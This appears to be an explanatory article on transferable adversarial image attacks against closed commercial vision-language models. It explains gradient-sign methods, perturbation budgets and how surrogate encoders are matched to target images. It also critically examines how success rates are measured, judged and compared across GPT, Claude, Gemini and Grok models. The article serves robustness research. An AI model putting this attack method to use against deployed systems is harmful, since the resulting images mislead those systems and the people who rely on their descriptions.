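# Transfer of adversarial image perturbations from open models to closed commercial models

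## What is a transfer attack, and what are budget and step size?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixel values that makes a machine-learning model misread the image. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an open model, one whose internals anyone can download, and then gives the altered image to a different model, hoping that model will misread it too. Researchers first studied transfer attacks on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Since about 2023, many have turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The best-known VLMs, in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, are closed commercial products, so an outsider cannot compute a perturbation on them directly.

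Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, started with a computer-generated picture of an avocado-shaped armchair. BLIP-2, an open VLM, correctly captioned it as a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado. They chose "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911" as the answer they wanted instead, and added a perturbation to the picture. BLIP-2 then captioned it as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

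BLIP-2 is the victim here, the model that the attacker wants to fool. An attacker who has the victim's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has white-box access and can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would move the model's output closer to some goal or further away, and how strongly. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read answers, but doesn't have the weights or gradients. Everyone outside the company that owns a closed commercial model has only black-box access to it. These attackers can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate, which is one or more open models whose gradients are available to them. Transfer means that the perturbation also works on a victim that wasn't used to compute it.

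The armchair attack was targeted because only an answer about a sports car counted as success. An untargeted attack would also have succeeded if BLIP-2 had called the armchair a wooden bench. *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports that getting an unrelated answer out of a large VLM is much easier than getting a chosen one. An untargeted success can also be a trivial error, such as a classifier confusing a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which an attack works, and it means little unless the reader knows what the judge accepted as success.

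An attacker can also use queries against a black box. In a query-based attack, the attacker adds many random patterns to the image, submits each version to the victim and measures how much closer each answer comes to the wanted text. An average of the patterns, weighted by how much each one helped or hurt, then approximates the gradient that the attacker could not compute. Zhao and colleagues used 100 queries for each of 8 steps, or roughly 800 for one picture. On LLaVA, another open VLM, they scored the similarity between the model's answers and the target text. The score was 0.388 for clean, unrelated images, 0.400 for transfer alone and 0.542 for transfer followed by queries. They present the armchair, too, as a product of the combined method, so it is not a case of pure transfer. Against a commercial system, 800 near-identical uploads cost money and are visible to the provider, whereas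 a transfer attacker sends nothing until the image is finished.

### The budget

Without a limit the task would be trivial, because the attacker could simply replace the armchair with a car. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. A colour image stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, and the budget caps how far any one of them may move. With δ for the perturbation and δⱼ for the change to the j-th value, the rule is

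‖δ‖∞ = maxⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity"), which is just the largest single change anywhere in the image.

| Budget ε | Fraction of the pixel range | What a value of 120 may become |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 116 to 124 |
| 8 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 112 to 128 |
| 16 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 104 to 136 |

Papers use different scales for the same budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, always give ε on the 0 to 255 scale, while *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses fractions, 4/255 and 8/255. An ε of 8 in one paper is therefore the same budget as an ε of about 0.031 in another. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 by default. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and mostly used ε = 16.

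The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,104. Turning one square of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white, with the rest of the image unchanged, gives nearly the same norm, but anyone would see the square. Neither norm directly measures visibility, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8 rules out conspicuous patches like this one while allowing a faint change everywhere.

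*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why a change as small as 8 levels in 255 can affect a classifier. It uses a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, which grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. In the paper's best-known example, a change equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image made a classifier label a panda a gibbon.

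The argument is approximate for deep networks because they are not linear. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues still considered the causes of the vulnerability an open question.

### From one signed step to many

The same reasoning gives the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from that label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is ∇ₓL. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the formula uses the target label t instead of y and a minus sign instead of the plus, because the attacker wants to lower the loss for t.

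FGSM relies on a gradient measured at the clean image and then jumps to the edge of the budget, where that gradient may no longer hold. The iterated version (I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method) takes smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh each time. In its targeted form:

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip( xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, t)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The step size α is the amount by which a pixel value moves in one update. Clip enforces the budget by setting any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255.

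For example, one pixel on the armchair might have a red value of 120, with a budget of ε = 4 and a step size of α = 3. That step is large for such a small budget, but it means the example reaches the limit quickly.

| Update | Direction that lowers the loss | Before clipping | After clipping | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 123 | 123 | +3 |
| 2 | up | 126 | 124 | +4 |
| 3 | down | 121 | 121 | +1 |

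In the second update, the value exceeds its maximum of 124, and Clip resets it to 124. By the third, the other pixels have also changed and the gradient at this one has changed sign, so the value decreases. FGSM would have gone straight to 124 and stopped there. ε limits how far a value may move from its original, and α sets how far it moves in each update. Real attacks use smaller steps relative to the budget than this example does. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and ε = 16 with 20 updates. Li and colleagues mostly used the same α and ε with 300 updates, enough for a value to cross its whole permitted range several times.

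Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, is nearly the same as I-FGSM. *Torchattacks* (2020), which presents a software library of attacks, describes PGD as starting from the clean image plus random noise within the budget and then repeating the signed steps. After each step, PGD projects the image back to the nearest one that the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this projection is the clipping just described, so papers on VLMs treat I-FGSM and PGD as more or less interchangeable. Either one is a simple gradient attack when it is run on one surrogate with no further aid to transfer. The usual aids are randomly cropping the image between steps and using an ensemble, which means attacking several surrogates at once by averaging their gradients or losses.

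### Aiming at the vision encoder

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the loss for a wanted label is easy to write down, but a VLM answers in free text. Looking at a VLM's components helps show what an attacker can target instead.

BLIP-2 has three components, and many open VLMs have a similar design. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into a fixed grid of square patches and process them together. A connector, called the querying transformer in BLIP-2, converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The language model then writes the answer from the converted vectors and the user's text. BLIP-2 used T5 as its language model, and LLaVA used Vicuna-13B.

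The language model receives the picture only through the encoder. If the encoder's output for the armchair resembles its output for a sports car, everything downstream works from car-like vectors, and the attacker never needs to attack the language model directly. Li and colleagues suggest that this holds for models that reason at length before answering, since they reason in text while the vision component stays much the same.

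Encoders are also the part that developers share most freely. The best-known open family is CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) lists LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo as users of OpenAI's CLIP encoder, and BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as users of a variant, EVA-CLIP. An attacker with the right CLIP model therefore has a copy or close variant of the victim's encoder. Attackers can't be sure of such a match with closed systems, because their makers do not disclose the encoder or its training data. Li and colleagues could only hypothesise that different models represent images similarly enough for an attack to carry over.

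What the attacker would like is the smallest δ for which the victim's answer equals the target text. Nobody can solve that problem directly without the victim's gradients. Zhao and colleagues therefore put a surrogate encoder in the victim's place and a target image in the place of the target text; a text-to-image generator can supply the image, here a sketch of a Porsche. With f for the surrogate encoder, x for the clean image and z for the target image, the problem in the form that Li and colleagues give it (leaving out resizing and similar preparation) becomes

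maximise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(z) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂) is the cosine similarity of two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If encoders produced vectors of only two numbers, the armchair might sit at (1, 0) and the car at (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A perturbation that moved the armchair's vector to (0.6, 0.8) would raise the cosine to 0.8. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the procedure is the iterated one above with cosine similarity as the quantity to raise: compute the similarity, trace its gradient back through the encoder to the pixels, take a signed step of α, clip, repeat.

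The idea is older than VLMs. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a method by Sabour and others that made one image resemble another in the inner layers of a classifier, also under an ℓ∞ budget.

CLIP can compare an image with a text directly, so an attack can match the perturbed image to the target text instead of to a target image. Zhao and colleagues tried both. On one CLIP surrogate, text matching raised the similarity between the perturbed image and the target text to 0.570, while image matching reached only 0.302. On the victim models, image matching did better. MiniGPT-4's answers scored 0.522 against the target text after image matching and 0.443 after text matching, from a baseline of 0.417 on clean images. They interpreted this as overfitting, because the text objective relied on peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim did not have. A high score on the surrogate is therefore a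 poor guide to transfer, even between open models. Image matching has remained the usual starting point. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective and constraint in its attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then adds crops, extra target images and an ensemble to improve transfer.

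## When does an attack count as a success, and how reliable are the rates?

A VLM answers in free text, so someone has to decide whether "a vehicle in a winter landscape" is close enough to a target image of a sports car in the snow to count as a success. Much of the recent work on commercial models follows Li and colleagues, who used two measures.

### Similarity score and keyword rate

For the first measure, the victim describes both the perturbed image and the target image. A second language model, the judge, rates how similar the two descriptions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.3, and the ASR is the share of images for which it succeeds. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions of completely different subjects score 0 to 0.2, those that share a general theme but differ otherwise score 0.3 to 0.5, those with the same subject but missing details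 score 0.5 to 0.7, and those that agree in their core meaning score higher. An attack can therefore succeed when the two descriptions share only a general theme.

The second measure is the keyword matching rate (KMR). People label each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them appear in the victim model's description of the perturbed image. Near-synonyms count, so "chew" can match "bite". An image passes the 0.25 threshold if at least one keyword matches, the 0.5 threshold if more than half match, and the 1.0 threshold if all match.

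As an invented example, take the avocado armchair again, with a photograph of a red sports car parked in the snow as the target and "car, parked, snow" as the keywords. Five different perturbations might produce these answers:

| Victim's description | Similarity | Above 0.3? | Keywords matched | KMR thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A green armchair shaped like an avocado | 0.0 | no | 0 of 3 | none |
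| A green armchair standing in the snow | 0.2 | no | 1 of 3 | 0.25 |
| A tractor on a country road | 0.4 | yes | 0 of 3 | none |
| A red car driving through snow | 0.8 | yes | 2 of 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| A red sports car parked on a snowy street | 0.9 | yes | 3 of 3 | all |

The ASR is 60%, and the KMR is 60%, 40% and 20% at the three thresholds. The two 60% figures count different sets of images, because the tractor passes only on similarity and the armchair in the snow passes only on keywords.

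Real results show the same spread. On 100 images, Li and colleagues' M-Attack reached an ASR of 95% against GPT-4o, but the KMR was 82%, 54% and 13%, from the loosest threshold to the strictest. At the strictest, GPT-4o's description included every keyword for about one image in eight.

### How much the threshold matters

Li and colleagues also scored 1,000 images at a range of similarity thresholds. They compared M-Attack with AnyAttack, an earlier method that trains a network to produce perturbations.

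| Similarity threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o, raising the success threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 means that a quarter of all images no longer count as successes. The rates don't change between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the judge gives only a few distinct scores. If so, a slightly stricter judge could push many images below the threshold at once.

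The threshold also changes how methods compare. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate is about twice AnyAttack's at a threshold of 0.3 and more than seven times AnyAttack's at 0.4. On Claude 3.5, the two methods switch order between those thresholds, but both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Fewer papers report results at stricter thresholds. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.8 for its own method and for a re-run of M-Attack. Success rates on closed models ranged from 2.1% to 22.4% for M-Attack and from 17.7% to 54.3% for the newer method.

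### What 100 images can show

Most of these rates come from 100 pairs of a clean image and a target image. If the true success rate is p and the researchers draw n pairs at random, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 60 successes in 100 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.4% to 69.6%. Wilson's formula, which behaves better near 0 and 100%, gives 50.2% to 69.1%. With 1,000 pairs, the interval would be about 3 points either way. Even 0 successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

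Many published differences are too small to establish with 100 image pairs. On GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 40% for M-Attack and 44% for FOA-Attack, a rival that also matches local features of the two images. With 100 pairs, that gap is too small to show which is better. On 1,000 pairs they found 28% and 36%, and a gap of 8 points at that sample size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their own method, M-Attack-V2, reached 60% on the 100 pairs. Its 20-point lead over M-Attack is real, but the size of the lead is uncertain. If the two rates are treated as independent samples, the true lead could be anywhere from 6 to 34 points.

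Larger samples have tended to give lower rates. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 86.8% when Li and colleagues went from 100 images to 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 89% to 98% and 85% to 89%, barely touch, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The success rate of over 90% claimed in the paper's subtitle holds on GPT-4o only for the smaller sample.

### One method, several rates

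Zhao and colleagues report several success rates for M-Attack-V2 on the same model. All figures in the table below use ε = 16 and the paper's standard settings. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are two other OpenAI models.

| Victim | Main comparison, 100 pairs | Budget comparison, 100 pairs | Step-size comparison, 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 68% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 64% | 69% | 52% |
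| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 58% | 72% | 61% |

The last column covers ten times as many pairs as the others. Its interval for GPT-6 Astra is about 50% to 56%. A rate of 60% on 100 pairs is consistent with that interval, but 68% is hard to reconcile with it.

The differences between the first three columns are harder to explain. The paper describes the same budget, number of steps, step size, surrogates and random seed for all three, and gives no reason for the differences. If the 100 pairs were also the same, as the protocol suggests, the interval calculated above cannot account for the gaps, because it covers only the variation from drawing different images. In that case, something else must have varied between runs, and the rate on GPT-6 Luna differed by 18 points as a result.

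One possible cause of the variation is the victim model, since Zhao and colleagues queried the commercial models with default sampling, which can produce a different description of the same image each time. Fixing the seed makes the perturbation repeatable but doesn't affect the provider's servers. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tests another attack on closed models, notes that their interfaces offer no seed to set. The judge is also a commercial model and may score the same pair of texts differently each time. Providers also update their models, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. Running each image several times and reporting the spread would separate these causes. Until then, the 1,000-pair figure of 53% is the best single estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and a difference of under 10 points between two 100-pair runs deserves little weight.

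### Changing the judge

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge attacks on the older victim models and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge attacks on the newer ones. If the success rate is lower for a newer model, that model could be more robust, the judge could be stricter, or both.

The choice of judge may affect the rates. When Li and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-4o, the ASR (95%) was higher than the KMR at the loosest threshold (82%). Zhao and colleagues found the same order on GPT-5 with GPT-4o as judge (ASR 98%, KMR 89%). On GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol as judge, the order reversed (ASR 40%, KMR 51%). The newer judge may score similarity more strictly or match keywords more loosely, or the newer victims may write longer descriptions that match more keywords by chance. Scoring the old descriptions with the new judge would show whether the judge caused the reversal. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the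 victims, and in that case it grades its own descriptions.

The reliability of such judges depends on the task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they considerably overestimated attack success, with accuracy on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Those judges had to classify texts as harmful or not without a reference answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer agreed with it. It matched blind human labels on 99% of 300 items and was stricter than the human labels in all three disagreements. Judging similarity falls between these tasks. The judge has a reference text, but at 0.3 it must determine whether two descriptions are "related", and people could reasonably disagree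 about that.

Keywords reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) calls the keyword rate a "judgment-free cross-check" on the similarity score, but the version described above still involves judgment: a person decides which keywords matter, and a language model decides what counts as a synonym. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the matching outputs by hand. For their 1,000-pair test, Zhao and colleagues had human keywords for only 100 targets and used GPT-6 Astra to write the rest. On the 100 targets with both kinds, the pass-or-fail decisions agreed in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on the threshold, and the success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points.

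### Rivals re-run by competitors

Researchers who propose an attack usually run the older attacks themselves, and they have little incentive to make those attacks perform well. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) claims stronger targeted transfer than earlier methods, including on commercial models. When Zhao and colleagues ran it, its success rate was 1% to 4%. However, the method relies on generated reference images that its authors had not released, so Zhao and colleagues used the official code's fallback, which takes the target image as its own reference. Their result applies to that fallback, so it is weak evidence against the full method.

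They took more care elsewhere. For the 1,000-pair comparison, they used perturbed images released by the FOA-Attack team, which avoided errors from reimplementing the attack. They also noticed that the code for SSA-CWA, an older ensemble attack, reads its input files in alphabetical order, so they matched each output to the target it was made for. Otherwise, they could have scored working perturbations against the wrong targets and recorded them as failures.

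A third comparison controls for the choice of surrogates. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MPCAttack, which uses five surrogates, two of them from outside the CLIP family. Using the same five surrogates for both methods, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates on GPT-6 Astra of 48% for MPCAttack and 74% for M-Attack-V2. The comparison is still not independent, because Zhao and colleagues developed one of the two methods.

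Research on image classifiers has had the same problem for longer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings and found that some did not beat established baselines. One later variant had an average success rate of 36.3% across the victim models, compared with 38.3% for the plain momentum attack that preceded it. These rates are untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success, so they cannot be compared with the targeted rates for VLMs.

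Even among VLM papers, "ASR" can mean different things. In *On Success and Simplicity*, the victim model sees an altered image and an altered text and has to say whether they match. The attack succeeds if the model answers "mismatch", and invalid responses are excluded from the total. The test sets also differ. Li and colleagues took their main test images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FOA-Attack, used 1,000 clean images from that collection but drew its targets at random from MSCOCO, a large set of everyday photographs.

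### Successes by chance

An unperturbed image can also count as a success. If the target shows a man by the water, the keyword "man" will fit many unrelated photographs. Researchers can measure this by sending the clean images to the victim model and scoring its descriptions against the same targets. The main comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues don't include this baseline. The 2023 armchair paper reports scores for clean images, but for open models and with a different measure. In work on jailbreaks, where the aim is a forbidden answer, *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 45% for the unperturbed image, 46% for random noise and 60% for the full attack, so most of the full attack's rate is reached without any perturbation.

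For false descriptions, the results of a failed attack can be used to estimate the missing chance rates. AttackVLM, the transfer method from the armchair paper, barely works on current commercial models. On the 1,000 pairs, Zhao and colleagues found that it had an ASR of 1% to 4% and a KMR of 9% to 11% at the loosest threshold, 4% to 6% at the middle one and at most 1% at the strictest. If AttackVLM still has a slight effect, the true chance rates are lower.

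Chance therefore adds little to the ASR but a fair amount to the loosest keyword rate. Suppose one image in ten matches a keyword by accident, whatever the attack does. An attack that works on a share s of images then has a measured rate of s + 0.1(1 − s). M-Attack's KMR of 40% on GPT-6 Astra, at the loosest threshold on 1,000 pairs, would correspond to a true rate of about 33%. With a chance rate of 2%, its ASR of 28% would correspond to a true rate of about 27%.

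## Do perturbations made on open models fool closed commercial systems?

Perturbations made on open models often fool closed commercial ones. At ε = 16, the strongest published attack made each of six current commercial models give the attacker's chosen description for more than half of the images. The success rate depends heavily on the attack and the model attacked. AttackVLM, the method from the 2023 armchair paper, has had a success rate close to zero on every commercial model in later comparisons. The models that were easiest to fool in 2025 are now the hardest to fool.

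### From image labelling to Bard

Attacks on commercial systems predate VLMs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) computed perturbations on open image classifiers and used them to mislead Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. In 2023, AttackVLM extended transfer attacks to VLMs, using CLIP and BLIP encoders as surrogates, but its targets were open models.

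Later that year, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the ensemble attack SSA-CWA against Google's chatbot in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Li and colleagues report that it succeeded on 22% of images and that Bard rejected another 5%. Any wrong description counted as a success, so this was easier than the targeted attacks that followed. When Li and colleagues ran SSA-CWA as a targeted attack on three newer models, it succeeded on 4% to 9% of images.

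### 2025: GPT-4o falls, Claude mostly holds

That comparison was part of the test that introduced M-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. The test used 100 clean images, a budget of ε = 16 and the similarity threshold of 0.3. The success rates were:

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | One encoder | 2% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Ensemble | 2% | 1% | 0% |
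| SSA-CWA | Ensemble | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | Ensemble | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 95% | 78% | 29% |

AttackVLM's range covers three runs, each with a different encoder. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator to produce the altered picture, did no better, even though its average change per pixel value was slightly above what ε = 16 allows. An ensemble and a large perturbation were therefore not enough by themselves. A later section explains how M-Attack differs.

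When M-Attack was tested on 1,000 images instead of 100, its success rate dropped on GPT-4o but stayed almost the same on Gemini 2.0, at 76%. It succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4.5 and 37% against Claude 3.7, two models released shortly afterwards. These rates were similar to those for their predecessors.

A failed targeted attack can still damage the answer. Li and colleagues counted how many of the victims' descriptions contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" when the three older methods (AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA) failed. Depending on the attack, the share was 6% to 21% on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. Many of the perturbations that failed on Gemini therefore changed its description without producing the target. The success rate does not distinguish these cases from those where the victim described the image perfectly.

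### 2026: six current models

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on three OpenAI models and one each from Anthropic, xAI and Google. The surrogates were four CLIP encoders, two trained by OpenAI and two trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. The budget was again ε = 16. The middle columns below give success rates on 100 pairs, and the last gives M-Attack-V2's rate on 1,000 pairs.

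| Victim | AttackVLM | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0–2% | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1–3% | 40% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2–4% | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1–2% | 85% | 97% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1–2% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1–5% | 95% | 98% | 97% |

M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude, Gemini and Grok on nearly all of the 100 pairs, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. It failed against the OpenAI models on roughly a quarter to two-fifths of those pairs, and on 39% to 48% of the larger sample. The gap between the OpenAI models and the other three is much larger than sampling error and also appears with M-Attack.

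The rates were much lower under the strictest keyword measure. M-Attack-V2 reached 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 47% on Grok 4.7, 35% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16% to 20% on the three OpenAI models. So on Claude the attack almost always moved the description towards the target, but fewer than half of the descriptions contained every keyword a person had listed.

The type of clean image seems to matter less than the model being attacked. Zhao and colleagues also started from chest X-rays and overhead photographs of land, with the same everyday targets. In this test, which used older models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of the X-rays with GPT-4o, 95% with Gemini 2.5 and 83% with Claude 3.7. For the overhead photographs, the rates were 93%, 97% and 73%. The choice of target may matter more than the type of clean image. In their examples from GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks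 tended to have neat targets with the subject in the centre, but they gave no count.

### A second group's measurements

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind FOA-Attack, compares eight attacks on six commercial models, with 1,000 pairs per model. All the attacks except AdvDiffVLM used a budget of ε = 16 and the same five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the small open VLM InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. An attack counted as successful only if the similarity score was at least 0.5.

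| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 38% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 51% | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 53% | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 63% | 62% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 72% | 72% | 82% |

IAU-FOA, the team's new method, builds on FOA-Attack. Its average success rate across the six models was 75%, compared with 59% for MPCAttack, the next best. Some of that lead may come from tuning. Jia and colleagues chose three of IAU-FOA's settings by trying several values on these same commercial models, with 100 pairs each, and keeping the best. The chosen settings gave an average success rate of 85.5% on those 100 pairs and 75.0% on the 1,000. The perturbations still came only from open models, but an attacker who could not test on the target model first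 would have had to guess those settings.

This comparison and the main one by Zhao and colleagues share no victim models, so neither confirms the other's exact success rates. But both groups found OpenAI's models harder to fool than Anthropic's, and the second group found this with every attack that had more than negligible success. Both also found that M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack on every commercial model tested, a result that carries more weight coming from a team with a rival method.

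AnyAttack's measured success rate can vary widely with the test conditions. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on less than 1% of pairs with each of the six models, but Zhao and colleagues measured 22% to 39% on 1,000 pairs with newer models. Jia and colleagues' stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference, since AnyAttack's rate on GPT-4o also fell steeply once the threshold rose above 0.3. They also replaced AnyAttack's surrogates with their own five, which may have lowered its success rate further.

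Closed models were harder to fool than open ones under the same conditions. M-Attack averaged 59% across six open VLMs and 35% across the six commercial models, while M-Attack-V2 averaged 75% and 54%. IAU-FOA had the smallest gap of the four attacks, averaging 86% on the open models and 75% on the commercial ones. Two of the open victims and one surrogate belong to the InternVL3 family, so the open-model averages somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer to unrelated open models.

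### How the companies changed places

M-Attack is the best attack for comparing model generations, because both groups ran it and its basic method stayed the same. At the 0.3 threshold, it succeeded on 95% of 100 images against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 98% against GPT-5, but only 24% to 40% against the GPT-6 generation. Its success rate against Claude rose from 29% for Claude 3.5 to 37% for Claude 3.7 and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

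The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol as judge could have distorted this comparison. The results from Jia and colleagues help here because their judge was GPT-4o. Li and colleagues had also scored M-Attack at a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 images, so the two sets of rates can be put side by side:

| Company | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 61% | GPT-5.4: 22%; GPT-5.5: 29% |
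| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 6% | Sonnet 4.6: 43%; Opus 4.8: 54% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 44% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 31%; 3.5 Flash: 31% |

The reversal between OpenAI and Anthropic is just as clear here, so the newer judge cannot be its only cause. The two tests used different target images and surrogates, and the 2026 test limited descriptions to 25 words. These differences might raise or lower all the rates together, but they don't readily explain why OpenAI's rate fell by more than half while Anthropic's rose at least sevenfold.

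M-Attack seems to have become less effective against OpenAI's models only after GPT-5. It did at least as well on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o by both the similarity score and the keyword measures, but far worse on GPT-5.4. Google's models show no clear trend. Success rates at the 0.5 threshold were lower on the two 2026 models than on Gemini 2.0, but at the 0.3 threshold M-Attack's rate rose from 78% on Gemini 2.0 to 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

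A low success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness when the attack is weak. In the second group's test, M-Attack's average success rate was 23 points higher on the two Claude models than on the two GPT models. With IAU-FOA, the gap was 10 points. Much of the apparent robustness of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 therefore disappears when the attack improves.

### Does the choice of surrogate explain the differences?

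For the older models, experiments support one explanation, that some victims are fooled only by perturbations made on particular surrogates. Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack's ensemble. Without the CLIP encoder that uses 32-by-32-pixel patches, the success rate on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, while the rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly changed. Removing the LAION-trained encoder, which uses 14-by-14-pixel patches, reduced success most on the other two models, from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0.

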